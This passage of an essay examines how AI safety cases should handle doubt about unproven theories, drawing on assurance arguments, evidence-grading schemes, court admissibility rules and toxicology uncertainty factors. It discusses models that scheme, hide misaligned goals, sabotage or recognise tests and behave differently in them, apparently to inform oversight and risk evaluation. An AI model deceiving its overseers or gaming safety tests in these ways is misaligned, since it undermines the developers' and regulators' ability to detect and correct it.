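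This last stage needs some of the numbers again. In the invented case, one defeater is that researchers tuned the detector on role-play, and the developer has no experiment that refutes it. To call the doubt residual, the developer must estimate how likely it is to be right and how much harm would follow, which is the second half of Ord and colleagues' formula. If there is a 10% chance that the detector is misleading, and a 1% chance of serious harm if it is, the risk is 0.1%. That is twice the board's limit, so the developer can't treat the doubt as residual and the case fails.

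### Weighing the evidence

Logic can't tell reviewers how strongly a measurement supports a claim. For this, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several measures, including one that I. J. Good and Alan Turing used for codebreaking in the Second World War. For evidence E and claim C:

weight of evidence = log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]

The measure compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. If the two likelihoods are equal, the evidence has zero weight.

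Suppose the detector stays quiet on 95% of models without hidden goals, but also on 60% of models that have them. Its silence then has a weight of log₁₀(0.95/0.60), or about 0.2. A reviewer who was 95% sure that the model had no hidden goals would become about 97% sure, but almost all of that confidence was there before the test. If the detector stayed quiet on only 5% of models with hidden goals, the weight would be about 1.3, enough to take a reviewer from 80% sure to almost 99%.

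The hard part is estimating how often the detector misses models that have hidden goals. Researchers would need a set of such models, and building one raises the labelling problem that Smith and colleagues described. The formula doesn't solve that problem, but it identifies which experiment the developer should fund.

Running the same test again adds little. Once the detector has stayed quiet through a thousand conversations, we would expect it to stay quiet through the next thousand, whether or not the theory behind it is right. Bloomfield and Rushby use the rules of probability to show that new evidence helps most when it would be surprising given the old evidence alone, but expected if the claim is true. So a completely different kind of test usually adds more than a longer run of the first one.

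Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that evidence for a claim may not support everything the claim implies. Drawing an ace from a pack supports the claim that the card is the ace of hearts, which implies that the card is red, but an ace is no evidence about colour. Similarly, good behaviour in tests supports the claim that a model behaves well both in tests and after release, but it may support only the first half. They therefore demand separate support for each part of a combined claim.

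### Theories that nobody can certify yet

All this is much easier when reviewers can take the underlying theories as given. Bloomfield and Rushby use an example that Michael Holloway of NASA invented for teaching, in which a teenager, Jon, asks his father whether his friend Tim can drive him to a game. The argument that Tim is a safe driver covers his legal qualifications, accident record, reputation and anything in his life that might be affecting his driving. The father may wonder whether those are the right four topics, but Bloomfield and Rushby would leave that question to specialists in how safely young men drive.

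Interpretability researchers have no record for detectors of hidden goals comparable to the many crashes that road safety specialists can learn from. If these researchers can't certify a theory, the reviewers of the safety case have to judge it, and they may know a lot about safety but little about the inside of neural networks. They could let the developer state the theory as an assumption, but anyone may attach a defeater to an assumption. An obvious defeater is that nobody has shown the theory to work on models of this kind, and the conclusion has no support while that defeater is open.

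Doubt about the theory therefore either leaves a safety argument at full weight or removes its weight entirely. A detector that is probably right is treated the same as one that is probably wrong if both have an open defeater too serious to leave unresolved. This gives developers a strong reason to do the missing research, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to choose between two models this month when neither has a sound case.

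### Reporting the doubts that are gone

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), offer a way to report progress while some doubts remain. Following Francis Bacon, they argue that people should trust a claim only to the extent that they have eliminated reasons to doubt it. By this standard, a successful test adds support only once someone can say which doubt it removes.

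Their approach, eliminative argumentation, uses three kinds of defeater, which they illustrate with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater is a counter-example to the conclusion, such as Tweety being a penguin. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as Tweety being a bat. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows even if the evidence is true, such as Tweety being a bird too young to fly. Doubts about a scientific theory are usually undercutting, as when the detector did stay quiet but its silence may not mean what the developer thinks.

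In their main example, Goodenough and colleagues consider a manufacturer's claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. Experts have reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and the logs show no user errors. Goodenough and colleagues list six doubts, including that the experts may have reviewed an out-of-date design. They count four as eliminated and report confidence of "4 out of 6". They insist that this is not a fraction, so it doesn't mean the claim is 67% likely to be true. The two remaining doubts are that the trials may not have involved typical users or typical conditions. Both concern differences between testing and actual use, which are also a common weakness of AI safety cases.

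Counting answered doubts doesn't penalise a developer for listing a doubt and answering it, unlike the numerical methods that Barrett and colleagues tried. But the developer could raise its score from 4 out of 6 to 44 out of 46 by adding and answering 40 easy doubts, with the two serious ones still open. Goodenough and colleagues say the total is "not so interesting" and that people should look at the doubts that remain. A board would learn more from reading the two open doubts than from either score.

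### A calculation that misses a fatal flaw

The best evidence against starting with numbers comes from Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017). They reviewed twelve published techniques and, where they could, changed the inputs to the inventors' own examples to see whether the answers became absurd. They found counterexamples to nine techniques. The other three had no suitable worked example.

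One technique, by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng, uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked probabilities. In the example, the argument is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. The engineers are 90% confident that they eliminated both and 85% confident that their list of hazards is complete. The network gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in the list to 99.9%, the result rose to 90.0%. When they cut it to 0.1%, meaning that the engineers almost certainly missed a hazard, the result fell only to 86.4%.

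With L for confidence in the list, all three results fit a simple formula:

0.9 × [1 − 0.04 × (1 − L)]

The list can remove only 4% of the original confidence, however bad it is. Zhao and colleagues had themselves called the relevant settings "very arbitrary". The calculation was correct, and only someone who thought about what an incomplete list means would have noticed the problem.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that techniques like this one use a single calculation to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. Their reviewers would reject outright the list that is almost certainly incomplete. Their rule for sideclaims gives much more sensible answers for the other two cases, 76.5% for the original example and 89.9% for the optimistic one.

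Bloomfield and Rushby's reply to another counterexample is weaker. Some techniques average the confidence in different hazards, so one hazard at 95% and another at 50% give 72.5%. If engineers relabel the first hazard as ten smaller ones, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They call the example contrived, because splitting the evidence into ten parts should lower confidence in each part. That is true of a test campaign, but Graydon and Holloway point out that engineers can redraw the boundaries between hazards without changing the evidence.

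Graydon and Holloway also complain that hardly anyone has checked whether these techniques work. They found some empirical support for two of the twelve, from an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They suggest testing whether different analysts get similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Reviewing by defeaters needs the same kind of test. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the systematic use of defeaters as new and in need of further evaluation.

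The Challenger disaster is still a good argument for Assurance 2.0. The engineers' worry about the O-ring seals in cold weather would have been a defeater, and the managers' low risk estimate would not have answered it. Someone would have had to show that the seals worked at that temperature, or postpone the launch. The Bay of Pigs is a warning to both sides, because Assurance 2.0 also relies on terms as vague as "fair chance". Reviewers have to agree about which doubts are "credible" and which risks are "negligible", and a company in a hurry to release a model may read those words very differently from an outside critic.

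### Criticism from established safety engineering

Some safety engineers think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object most to the timing, because AI safety cases tend to justify releasing a model that the developer has already built. They argue that aerospace systems are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because planes don't crash in tests. Work on a safety case should start with the design and continue until the company retires the system. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before a training run continues is a step in this direction.

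Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published argument about cyberattacks for linking evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, without the argument that should connect them. This matters for a young science because the developer would state its theory in the missing argument, and a reviewer would attach a doubt there.

They also find it unclear what counts as a hazard. For example, accidentally training a model towards the wrong goal could count as a hazard in itself, or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. Developers of frontier AI also have no equivalent of ISO 26262, the industry standard that carmakers can use to find the level of safety they must reach.

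The paper includes a worked safety case about two dangers: a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims, and one that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, it covers controls during development, at release and afterwards. A developer that starts early has more ways to avoid relying on a young theory. For example, it could keep dangerous biology out of the training data, and so depend less on forecasts of what the finished model can do.

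But a better process can't supply a missing theory. Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, in which a new training method cut a model's rate of scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. That would be reasonable if the tests measured scheming. But if the training mainly taught the model to recognise tests, the real rate could be much higher, and careful records of each development decision wouldn't reveal it.

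### Doubts nobody has thought of

A list of answered doubts contains only the doubts that somebody raised. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford calls a similar problem in science "the problem of unconceived alternatives". Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals. This is reliable only if they considered all the serious rivals, and Stanford argues that in the past they often failed to. For example, Darwin proposed that an animal's body parts send particles to its reproductive organs, and that these particles pass its traits to its young. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and offspring might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material.

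Assurance 2.0 does account for this worry. An argument that works through a list of hazards needs a sideclaim that the list is complete, so all the doubts nobody has thought of are covered by one large doubt about whether it is. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest answering that doubt with evidence that the developer diligently applied a well-accepted method of finding hazards. Aviation has such methods, partly because investigators have learned from crashes what earlier engineers missed. Researchers looking for hidden goals in language models have had little chance to learn this way, so the doubt about completeness remains even if they have answered every specific one.

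A reviewer who calls a safety case indefeasible is also predicting that nothing people learn later will overturn it. For MC/DC testing, that means predicting that a well-explored subject holds no more important surprises. A reviewer who said the same of a deception detector would have to predict what interpretability researchers won't discover, when they are still working out what to count as deception. Physicists made this kind of prediction about the collider argument, in a much older science, and were proved wrong when Tegmark and Bostrom found the flaw in it.

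Two teams can get a rough estimate of how many doubts there are by listing them separately and comparing the lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If each team finds 20 doubts and 16 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25, and the teams have found 24 of them. If only 4 are the same, the estimate is 100, and they have found 36. The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that all doubts are equally easy to find. Researchers who learned a new subject from the same few papers tend to miss the same things, so both lists could omit the most important doubt even if they overlap heavily.

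## Grading the strength of knowledge behind a claim

Two developers each report a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm over a year. One took the figure from ten million hours of operating records, and the other got it by asking three experts. Most boards would trust the first figure more, but they couldn't tell which was which from the numbers alone. Terje Aven, a risk scientist at the University of Stavanger, wants analysts to grade the strength of the knowledge behind each figure and publish the grade next to it. Reviewers could also use the grade to record doubts that they can neither answer nor measure.

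### What the number leaves out

In slides on food safety, Aven writes a probability as P(A|K), the probability of an event A given background knowledge K. An analyst can always assign such a probability, because it only expresses a degree of belief. But K may contain little, or consist mainly of assumptions, and readers usually see only the number. In the invented safety case, K includes both sideclaims. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) go further and question whether probabilities can properly reflect what people know about rare catastrophes.

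With Ord and colleagues' formula, an analyst who doubts K can estimate the chance that the argument is unsound and include it in the total. This may make a grade unnecessary for a single decision that nobody can postpone. But the estimate of that chance depends on background knowledge of its own, which may be no more than a reviewer's hunch. A board that could wait, pay for another test or approve the model for only three months would want to know how strong the knowledge behind a risk estimate is, because that affects how much the estimate could change. Another year of data will hardly change a 0.1% estimate based on long records, while a single experiment could change a 0.1% estimate based on a hunch tenfold in either direction.

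Aven and his co-workers count knowledge as strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, experts broadly agree, there is enough reliable data, and the phenomena are well understood, with models that predict well. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) adapts these conditions to safety cases. The evidence must point consistently one way, and its interpretation must be uncontroversial. It must also come from, or be verified by, a trusted party with no conflict of interest. A new method can pass if qualified independent experts have examined it and found it appropriate, so a theory isn't disqualified just for being new.

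Hafver and colleagues then label each claim true, false or uncertain. If a sideclaim is not confidently true, the conclusion is uncertain, however good the rest of the evidence. Their example is software that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. Strong evidence from tests shows that it finds as many cracks as human experts do in the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person, and nobody has shown otherwise, so the claim that the software is as good as an expert inspection is uncertain.

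They also show how to turn this rule into a formula, with 50% standing for complete ignorance. If A is the evidence and B the sideclaim, confidence in the conclusion C is:

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B))

With 95% confidence in the detector's measurements and 70% in its sideclaim, Hafver and colleagues' formula gives 81.5%, while Bloomfield and Rushby's multiplication gives 66.5%. The difference comes entirely from treating ignorance as a 50% chance that the claim is true, which nothing in the evidence supports. Hafver and colleagues warn against using their own formula because its answers look more precise than the knowledge behind them. They have not yet tried the three-label version on a real case.

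### A pedigree for the invented case

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed a more detailed scheme in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). They called it NUSAP, after the five things it records for an estimate: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The spread is the margin of error. The assessment is an overall judgement, for example that the figure is optimistic. The pedigree describes and rates the process that produced the figure. The developer's entry might read "1 in 10,000; chance of serious harm per year; within a factor of three; optimistic", followed by the pedigree scores.

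Experts score a pedigree with a table called a pedigree matrix. Guidance from the Dutch environmental assessment agency, PBL, describes a scale from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong), with a written description of each level to make the scores less arbitrary. Different kinds of information need different criteria. Funtowicz and Ravetz's matrix for research has four:

- Theoretical structure runs from bare definitions at 0 to established theory at 4.
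- Data run from uneducated guesses to experimental results.
- Peer acceptance runs from none to total.
- Colleague consensus runs from "no opinion", through "embryonic field" and "competing schools", to agreement by "all but cranks".

None of these covers how much the tests differ from the intended use, so the table below adds a fifth row for this. The case and the scores are invented.

| Criterion | Detector | Scaling forecast |
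|---|---|---|
| Theoretical structure | 1: a statistical link between a signal and labelled examples | 1: a curve fitted to past results |
| Data | 1: educated guesses about which examples are deceptive | 4: direct measurements of the developer's smaller models |
| Peer acceptance | 1: few outside teams rely on the method | 3: many teams use formulas of this kind |
| Colleague consensus | 1: an embryonic field | 2: competing schools on whether abilities appear abruptly |
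| Range tested (added) | 1: small models that researchers trained to deceive | 1: only models smaller than this one |

A board should see the scores row by row, because the totals alone would make the forecast look fairly safe to rely on. The forecast totals 11 out of 20 and the detector 5, but the forecast scores no better than the detector on theory or tested range, the rows that matter if ability jumps at the new size. Excellent measurements of small models don't make up for either weakness.

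People can also disagree about the scores. Someone could give the detector 4 for data because the examples came from experiments, and ignore the possibility that researchers labelled them wrongly. The written descriptions reduce such disagreements but don't remove them.

Analysts using NUSAP can compare each input's pedigree with its influence on the result, and work first on the inputs that are both weak and influential. Both theories belong in that group because the overall risk depends heavily on each.

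### Climate, medicine and simulation

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, keeps likelihood and confidence on separate scales. Its authors, following guidance from 2010, rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Authors can therefore call an outcome likely but have only medium confidence in that judgement. A likelihood given without a confidence level implies high or very high confidence.

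The IPCC's label "limited evidence, high agreement" is useful for a young field in which a few teams share the same view. The IPCC counts theory as one kind of evidence, along with data, models and expert judgement, but doesn't score it separately.

Medical researchers use a scheme called GRADE to rate evidence about the effects of treatments as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers move the rating down for any of five reasons:

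- The studies have a risk of bias.
- Their results conflict.
- They are indirect, for example because the patients or the treatment differ from those in question.
- The estimate is imprecise.
- Researchers may have left unfavourable results unpublished.

Reviewers using GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, can raise a rating if the effect is large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. The rating applies to the estimated effect and not to the theory behind it, so a drug can earn a high rating even if nobody knows how it works. For AI, the most relevant part of GRADE is probably its criterion of indirectness. Good behaviour by last year's model is indirect evidence about this year's, even if the tests were faultless. The rest of GRADE is harder to transfer, because medical trials have countable outcomes, such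 as deaths, while AI researchers can rarely confirm whether a model had hidden goals.

The fourth scheme comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory where engineers rely on simulations of events they often can't test in full. William Oberkampf, Martin Pilch and Timothy Trucano published it in 2007 as *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*. Assessors rate six aspects of a simulation from 0 to 3: fidelity to the object's shape, physics, correctness of the code, numerical error, comparison with experiments, and analysis of uncertainty. At level 0, people rely on personal judgement with little or no assessment. Level 3 requires a formal assessment with independent review.

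Only the Sandia model and NUSAP have assessors score the theory itself. For physics, the Sandia model gives its lowest level to a model built purely by fitting data, and its top level requires a sound physical basis for extrapolating beyond the tests. A scaling law would score badly by that standard, however closely it fitted past results. Neither scheme transfers directly to AI, though. Sandia's engineers could justify extrapolation with established physics, but AI researchers have no equivalent yet for the link between a model's size and its ability to help a novice build a weapon.

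### Do readers understand grades, and do grades predict anything?

David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested the IPCC's likelihood words in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They gave volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability the IPCC authors had in mind. The volunteers took "very likely" to mean something less probable than intended, and "very unlikely" something more probable. Their answers also varied with their political ideology and their views on climate change.

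Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2014 follow-up across 24 countries and 17 languages. In both studies, printing the numerical range beside the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning. The experiments tested likelihood words, so they don't show how well people understand "medium confidence", which has no numerical range.

In *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low* (2016), Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues asked whether a GRADE rating predicts how well a finding will last. They examined the version of GRADE used by a network of US review centres. For medical questions that already had high-quality evidence, they prepared 160 documents representing bodies of evidence of varying quality. Professional reviewers graded the documents without relying on the final answer, and the researchers checked whether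 each document's estimate agreed with that answer.

Highly graded estimates held up less often than people who use the grades expected, and poorly graded ones held up more often than they expected. Given one estimate that held up and one that didn't, someone using the grades to tell which was which would be right about 57% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, which was within the margin of error.

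This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a grade to decide how much to discount a claim. GRADE's users have much more experience and far better data than anyone grading theories about AI, and its ratings still barely separated the findings that lasted from those that didn't. All the questions in the study had eventually attracted high-quality research, which may make them unusual. But unless someone gets a better result, it seems safer to read a grade as a list of known weaknesses than as a forecast of whether a claim will last. A low grade for the detector is not evidence that the model has hidden goals.

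### The words in AI risk reports

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the position of governments that may have to act before strong evidence is available. It discusses gaps in the evidence in prose, alongside its account of the risks.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, summarises its judgements as short ratings. The February entries below come from its *Risk Report* (2026), and the April entry comes from its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions.

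| Month in 2026 | Risk | Exact rating | What the rating conveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Sabotage by a model | "Very low but not negligible" | Size only |
| February | Automated research | "Very low" | Size only |
| February | Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | "Very low but not negligible" | Size only |
| February | New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | Size, then strength of knowledge |
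| April | Misalignment | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | Size and its direction |
| August | Misalignment | "low" | Size, raised because of uncertainty |

Only the rating for new kinds of weapon separates the size of the risk from the strength of the knowledge behind it. But the summary just below it lists the risks as "low" for every threat and omits the uncertainty.

The April document contains several discounts that a separate grade would record. Anthropic gave less weight than before to the good behaviour of earlier models because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up in ability than previous releases. It had also tried to train misaligned models on purpose, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. But it ran those experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, a much weaker model, which it said "significantly limits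 our confidence" that the findings carry over. Both discounts reflect doubts about the tested range, and the final rating does not show either of them.

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic believed that "our arguments likely still supported a lower risk designation". So its best guess about the danger stayed roughly the same, but its confidence in that guess fell, and the rating could only express this as a higher level of risk. Readers naturally took the change to mean that the risk itself had grown. The news site Axios reported it under the headline *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

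The summary of an earlier system card gave the alignment risk as "low", but the body said "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. A reader who saw "low" in the uncorrected summary and again in August could not have told which was a mistake and which was a considered response to uncertainty.

There is still a case for using one word. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the higher rating. Even after accepting all of Anthropic's main claims, Mowshowitz would have called the overall risk low, because the reasoning behind them might be wrong. He also noted that Anthropic rated one component, the risk that someone deliberately engineers misalignment, as low, so the total could hardly be very low. And many readers will remember one word at most, so the more cautious one is probably better. But if Anthropic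 later resolves the uncertainty and returns to "very low", people may think its models have become safer when only its knowledge has improved.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, went further in separating the two judgements when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives each major claim a verdict on whether METR agrees, a grade for the reasoning, and a grade for how clearly Anthropic presented the evidence. METR gave the main claim, that the risk was very low but not negligible, a verdict of "Agree" but graded its reasoning "Significant issue(s)". It was "Uncertain" about a claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. One concern was that the model might recognise tests and behave differently in them. Another was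 that the evidence about the limits of its abilities came mainly from a small staff survey.

METR's grades for reasoning depend partly on whether it agrees with the conclusion. It reserves the worst grade, "Critical issue(s)", for problems severe enough to make it disagree. A badly argued claim that METR believes for other reasons can therefore get a better grade.

In its review of Anthropic's evidence on automated research, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but called the evidence "inadequate to establish this". Anthropic's survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. It agreed because of its own later tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. METR's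 updated review still found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR said of the sabotage review that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence could only appear after release, so a board deciding whether to release a model doesn't have it. A bare "Agree" from a reviewer wouldn't show how much the agreement depended on that evidence.

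### What a decision-maker can do with a grade

A board could have a careful grade for every claim and still not know whether to release the model. GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the quality of the evidence, because a doctor may reasonably recommend a poorly tested drug to a dying patient who has little to lose. This separation also makes the evidence grade easy to override. Paul Alexander and colleagues found in 2014 that more than half of the strong recommendations in a set of World Health Organization guidelines rested on evidence that the organisation itself rated low or very low.

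Aven makes strong knowledge a condition of safety. On his slides, food is safe if the probabilities of bad outcomes are small enough and the knowledge supporting them is strong enough. In the invented case, if reviewers put the doubt about the theories at 3%, the overall risk is about 0.04%, just under the board's limit of 0.05%. But the pedigree table contains mostly low scores, so the 3% is little more than a guess, and 10% doubt would put the risk well over the limit. By Aven's standard, the developer has not shown that the model is safe. If the board's limit were 2%, the grade would make no difference, because the risk would be only 1% even if the theories were certain to be wrong. That 1% is also a guess and should be graded too. Aven leaves the decision-maker to set the required strength of knowledge.

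Hafver and colleagues offer a more practical way to handle a weak claim. They think reviewers should not accept an argument with any remaining uncertainty, but a developer can treat a poorly supported claim as an assumption if someone can control it, either by enforcing it or by noticing when it stops being true and responding in time. The scaling forecast might qualify, because the developer could block requests about dangerous biology and watch for people who get round the block. The safety argument would then depend much less on the formula. The detector is a harder case, because the developer would need another way to notice hidden goals, and it was relying on the detector because it had no good alternative.

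Anthropic already does something similar for biology. Its September system card says it is hard to tell with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 can significantly help people with basic training make known kinds of weapon. Anthropic therefore treats the model as though it can and applies the matching safeguards, including filters that check requests in real time and restrictions on who can bypass them. It also judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of weapon, but still restricted access to some advanced biology. Anthropic chose these responses to weak knowledge case by case, whereas some regulators fix the response in advance.

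## Rules that fix in advance how much an unproven theory counts

In the invented case, the risk is under the board's limit if doubt about the theories is set at 3%, and over it at 10%. Nobody can measure the doubt well enough to choose between those figures, and a board that has already announced a launch date will be tempted to choose 3%. A rule written in advance removes that choice. It might bar a safety case from using a detector until two outside teams have measured how often it fails, or require the developer to multiply by ten any risk estimate that rests on an untested theory.

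Rules like these are most useful to people who can't evaluate the science themselves, such as judges. Judges have to decide cases even though they trained in law and the experts they hear usually work for one side or the other.

### From acceptance to testing

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court in Washington refused to hear the results of a lie detector based on changes in blood pressure, because the method had not yet gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Judges can apply this rule easily, because they only have to find out what the specialists think. But the answer depends on who counts as a specialist, and courts can't use a good new method until the field accepts it.

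The Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Judges became "gatekeepers" who must decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid. The Court suggested five factors:

- whether anyone can test the theory, and has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
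- whether standards control how people use it
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

Many states have adopted similar rules, while others still use Frye or a version of it. Since 2023 the federal rule has also required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. That is a low bar for a safety case. If the invented board relied on an argument with a 51% chance of being sound, the risk would be about 0.5%, ten times its limit.

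Daubert's factors overlap with the five parts of theory maturity, but they have no weights or pass mark, so a judge could be impressed by a method's publications and overlook that nobody had measured its error rate.

### How bite marks got into court

A forensic dentist who compares bite marks first decides whether an injury is a bite, then judges whether a suspect's teeth could have made it. The method assumes that people's front teeth differ enough to tell them apart, and that skin records the differences accurately. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advised President Obama, examined the evidence for this and several other forensic methods in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) and found both assumptions in serious doubt.

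A widely cited 1984 paper measured 12 features of 397 bites in wax and put the chance of two bites matching at less than one in six trillion. It assumed, without evidence, that the features were unrelated. Researchers later scanned 344 sets of teeth. Under the same model, they had less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding even one match across five teeth, but they found 32. Skin also records bites much less accurately than wax, because it stretches so variably that the same teeth leave different marks.

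In one study, 38 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries and answered three basic questions about each injury, including whether it was a human bite. At least 90% of them agreed on all three answers for only 8 of the injuries. In two experiments with pigs, certified examiners wrongly declared a match about one time in six.

Jurors could not have known this. Mock jurors in an online experiment guessed that a bite-mark examiner would make a false match about once in a million comparisons. In the 1990s, juries convicted Levon Brooks and Kennedy Brewer of separate child murders almost entirely on bite-mark testimony. Each man spent more than 13 years in prison before DNA testing identified the real killer, who confessed to both murders.

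General acceptance is a poor safeguard if the field consists of bite-mark examiners. PCAST gives their belief in the method little weight, and points out that the Frye court asked about acceptance among physiologists and psychologists, not lie-detector examiners. In an Australian study, the most experienced dentists tended to disagree most about whether a mark came from teeth at all. Acceptance among interpretability researchers has a similar weakness, since many of them built the methods they would be vouching for.

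Courts still admitted bite-mark evidence after Daubert. Many kept admitting forensic methods because earlier courts had, relying on precedents set before anyone discovered the methods' problems. A rule can protect a bad method for decades if nobody has to re-examine the method.

### A pass mark for a method

PCAST wanted something stricter than a list of factors. It says a method has "foundational validity" if researchers have measured its repeatability (whether the same examiner gets the same result again), reproducibility (whether different examiners get the same result) and accuracy in experiments, and all three are good enough for the intended use. If a method relies on human judgement, researchers must give many examiners problems with known answers and count the mistakes.

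The studies need large samples that resemble real cases, and examiners who don't know the right answers. The researchers must choose their analysis in advance and make their data available, and the people in charge must have no stake in the result. More than one group has to reach a similar conclusion. Experience, certificates and professional codes can't make up for missing studies.

PCAST also wants juries to hear the highest error rate that the data reasonably allow. If examiners make no mistakes in n independent tests, the upper limit at 95% confidence is:

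1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes 100 independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 3%. With 10 tests, the limit is 26%. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the bureau had made 11 million identifications and knew of one mistake. But the FBI could count only the mistakes that had come to light. An AI developer would make the same error if it concluded that its model had deceived no one for a year because no deception had been found.

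The pass mark produced an awkward result. Fingerprint comparison passed because it had two well-designed studies, which put the upper limit on false matches at 1 in 306 and 1 in 18. Firearms comparison failed because it had only one, even though that study's upper limit of 1 in 46 was lower than the 1 in 18 from one of the fingerprint studies. But the wide gap between the two fingerprint results is a good reason to require more than one study.

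The council was more flexible about range. It approved software that interprets mixed DNA samples, but only for mixtures of up to three people. In a three-person mixture, the smallest contributor had to supply at least 20% of the DNA. Scientists can widen that range by publishing more tests. Detectors for AI models need the same kind of limited approval.

### Dividing by ten

Toxicologists often adjust for incomplete evidence by degrees instead of setting a pass-or-fail test. For many chemicals, the US Environmental Protection Agency sets a reference dose, which is roughly the amount a person could swallow every day for life without appreciable risk. The agency often starts from the highest dose that did no harm to laboratory animals and divides it by an uncertainty factor for each gap in the evidence.

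Suppose rats were given 30 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight each day for 90 days and came to no harm. Suppose also that nobody has studied the chemical's effects on reproduction over two generations.

| Gap in the evidence | Usual full factor | Factor for this chemical |
|---|---|---|
| People may be more sensitive than rats | 10 | 10 |
| Some people are more sensitive than others | 10 | 10 |
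| A short study has to stand in for a lifetime | 10 | 10 |
| The study found no harmless dose | 10 | 1 (it found one) |
| Important studies are missing | 10 | 3 (one is missing) |

The factors multiply to 3,000, so the reference dose is 30/3,000, or 0.01 milligrams per kilogram per day. A 60-kilogram adult could take 0.6 milligrams a day.

The last row is the closest thing in toxicology to a discount for a young science, because it allows for what a missing experiment might have found. The EPA's 2002 review of its method describes a factor of 3 when either a study of harm before birth or a two-generation study is missing, and 10 when both are. If the manufacturer runs the missing study and finds no harm at lower doses, the reference dose triples to 0.03. An equally reassuring lifetime study would then raise it to 0.3. The manufacturer therefore knows roughly how much each experiment could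 raise the reference dose before paying for it. The sliding scale also has a cutoff, because the review advises against setting any reference dose if the total factor would exceed 3,000.

Congress put a similar factor into law in 1996. When the EPA sets limits on pesticide residues in food, it must add a tenfold margin to protect infants and children, unless reliable data show that a different margin would be safe. Missing data therefore leave the manufacturer with a stricter limit.

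Ten is a round number, but researchers can check it against experience, as Michael Dourson and Jerry Stara did in *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors* (1983). When they compared short and long animal studies of the same chemicals, the harmless dose nearly always fell by less than a factor of ten from the short study to the long one. Multiplying several such factors probably makes many reference doses stricter than they need to be. But every manufacturer faces the same factors, and none can negotiate a smaller one just because a product is nearly ready.

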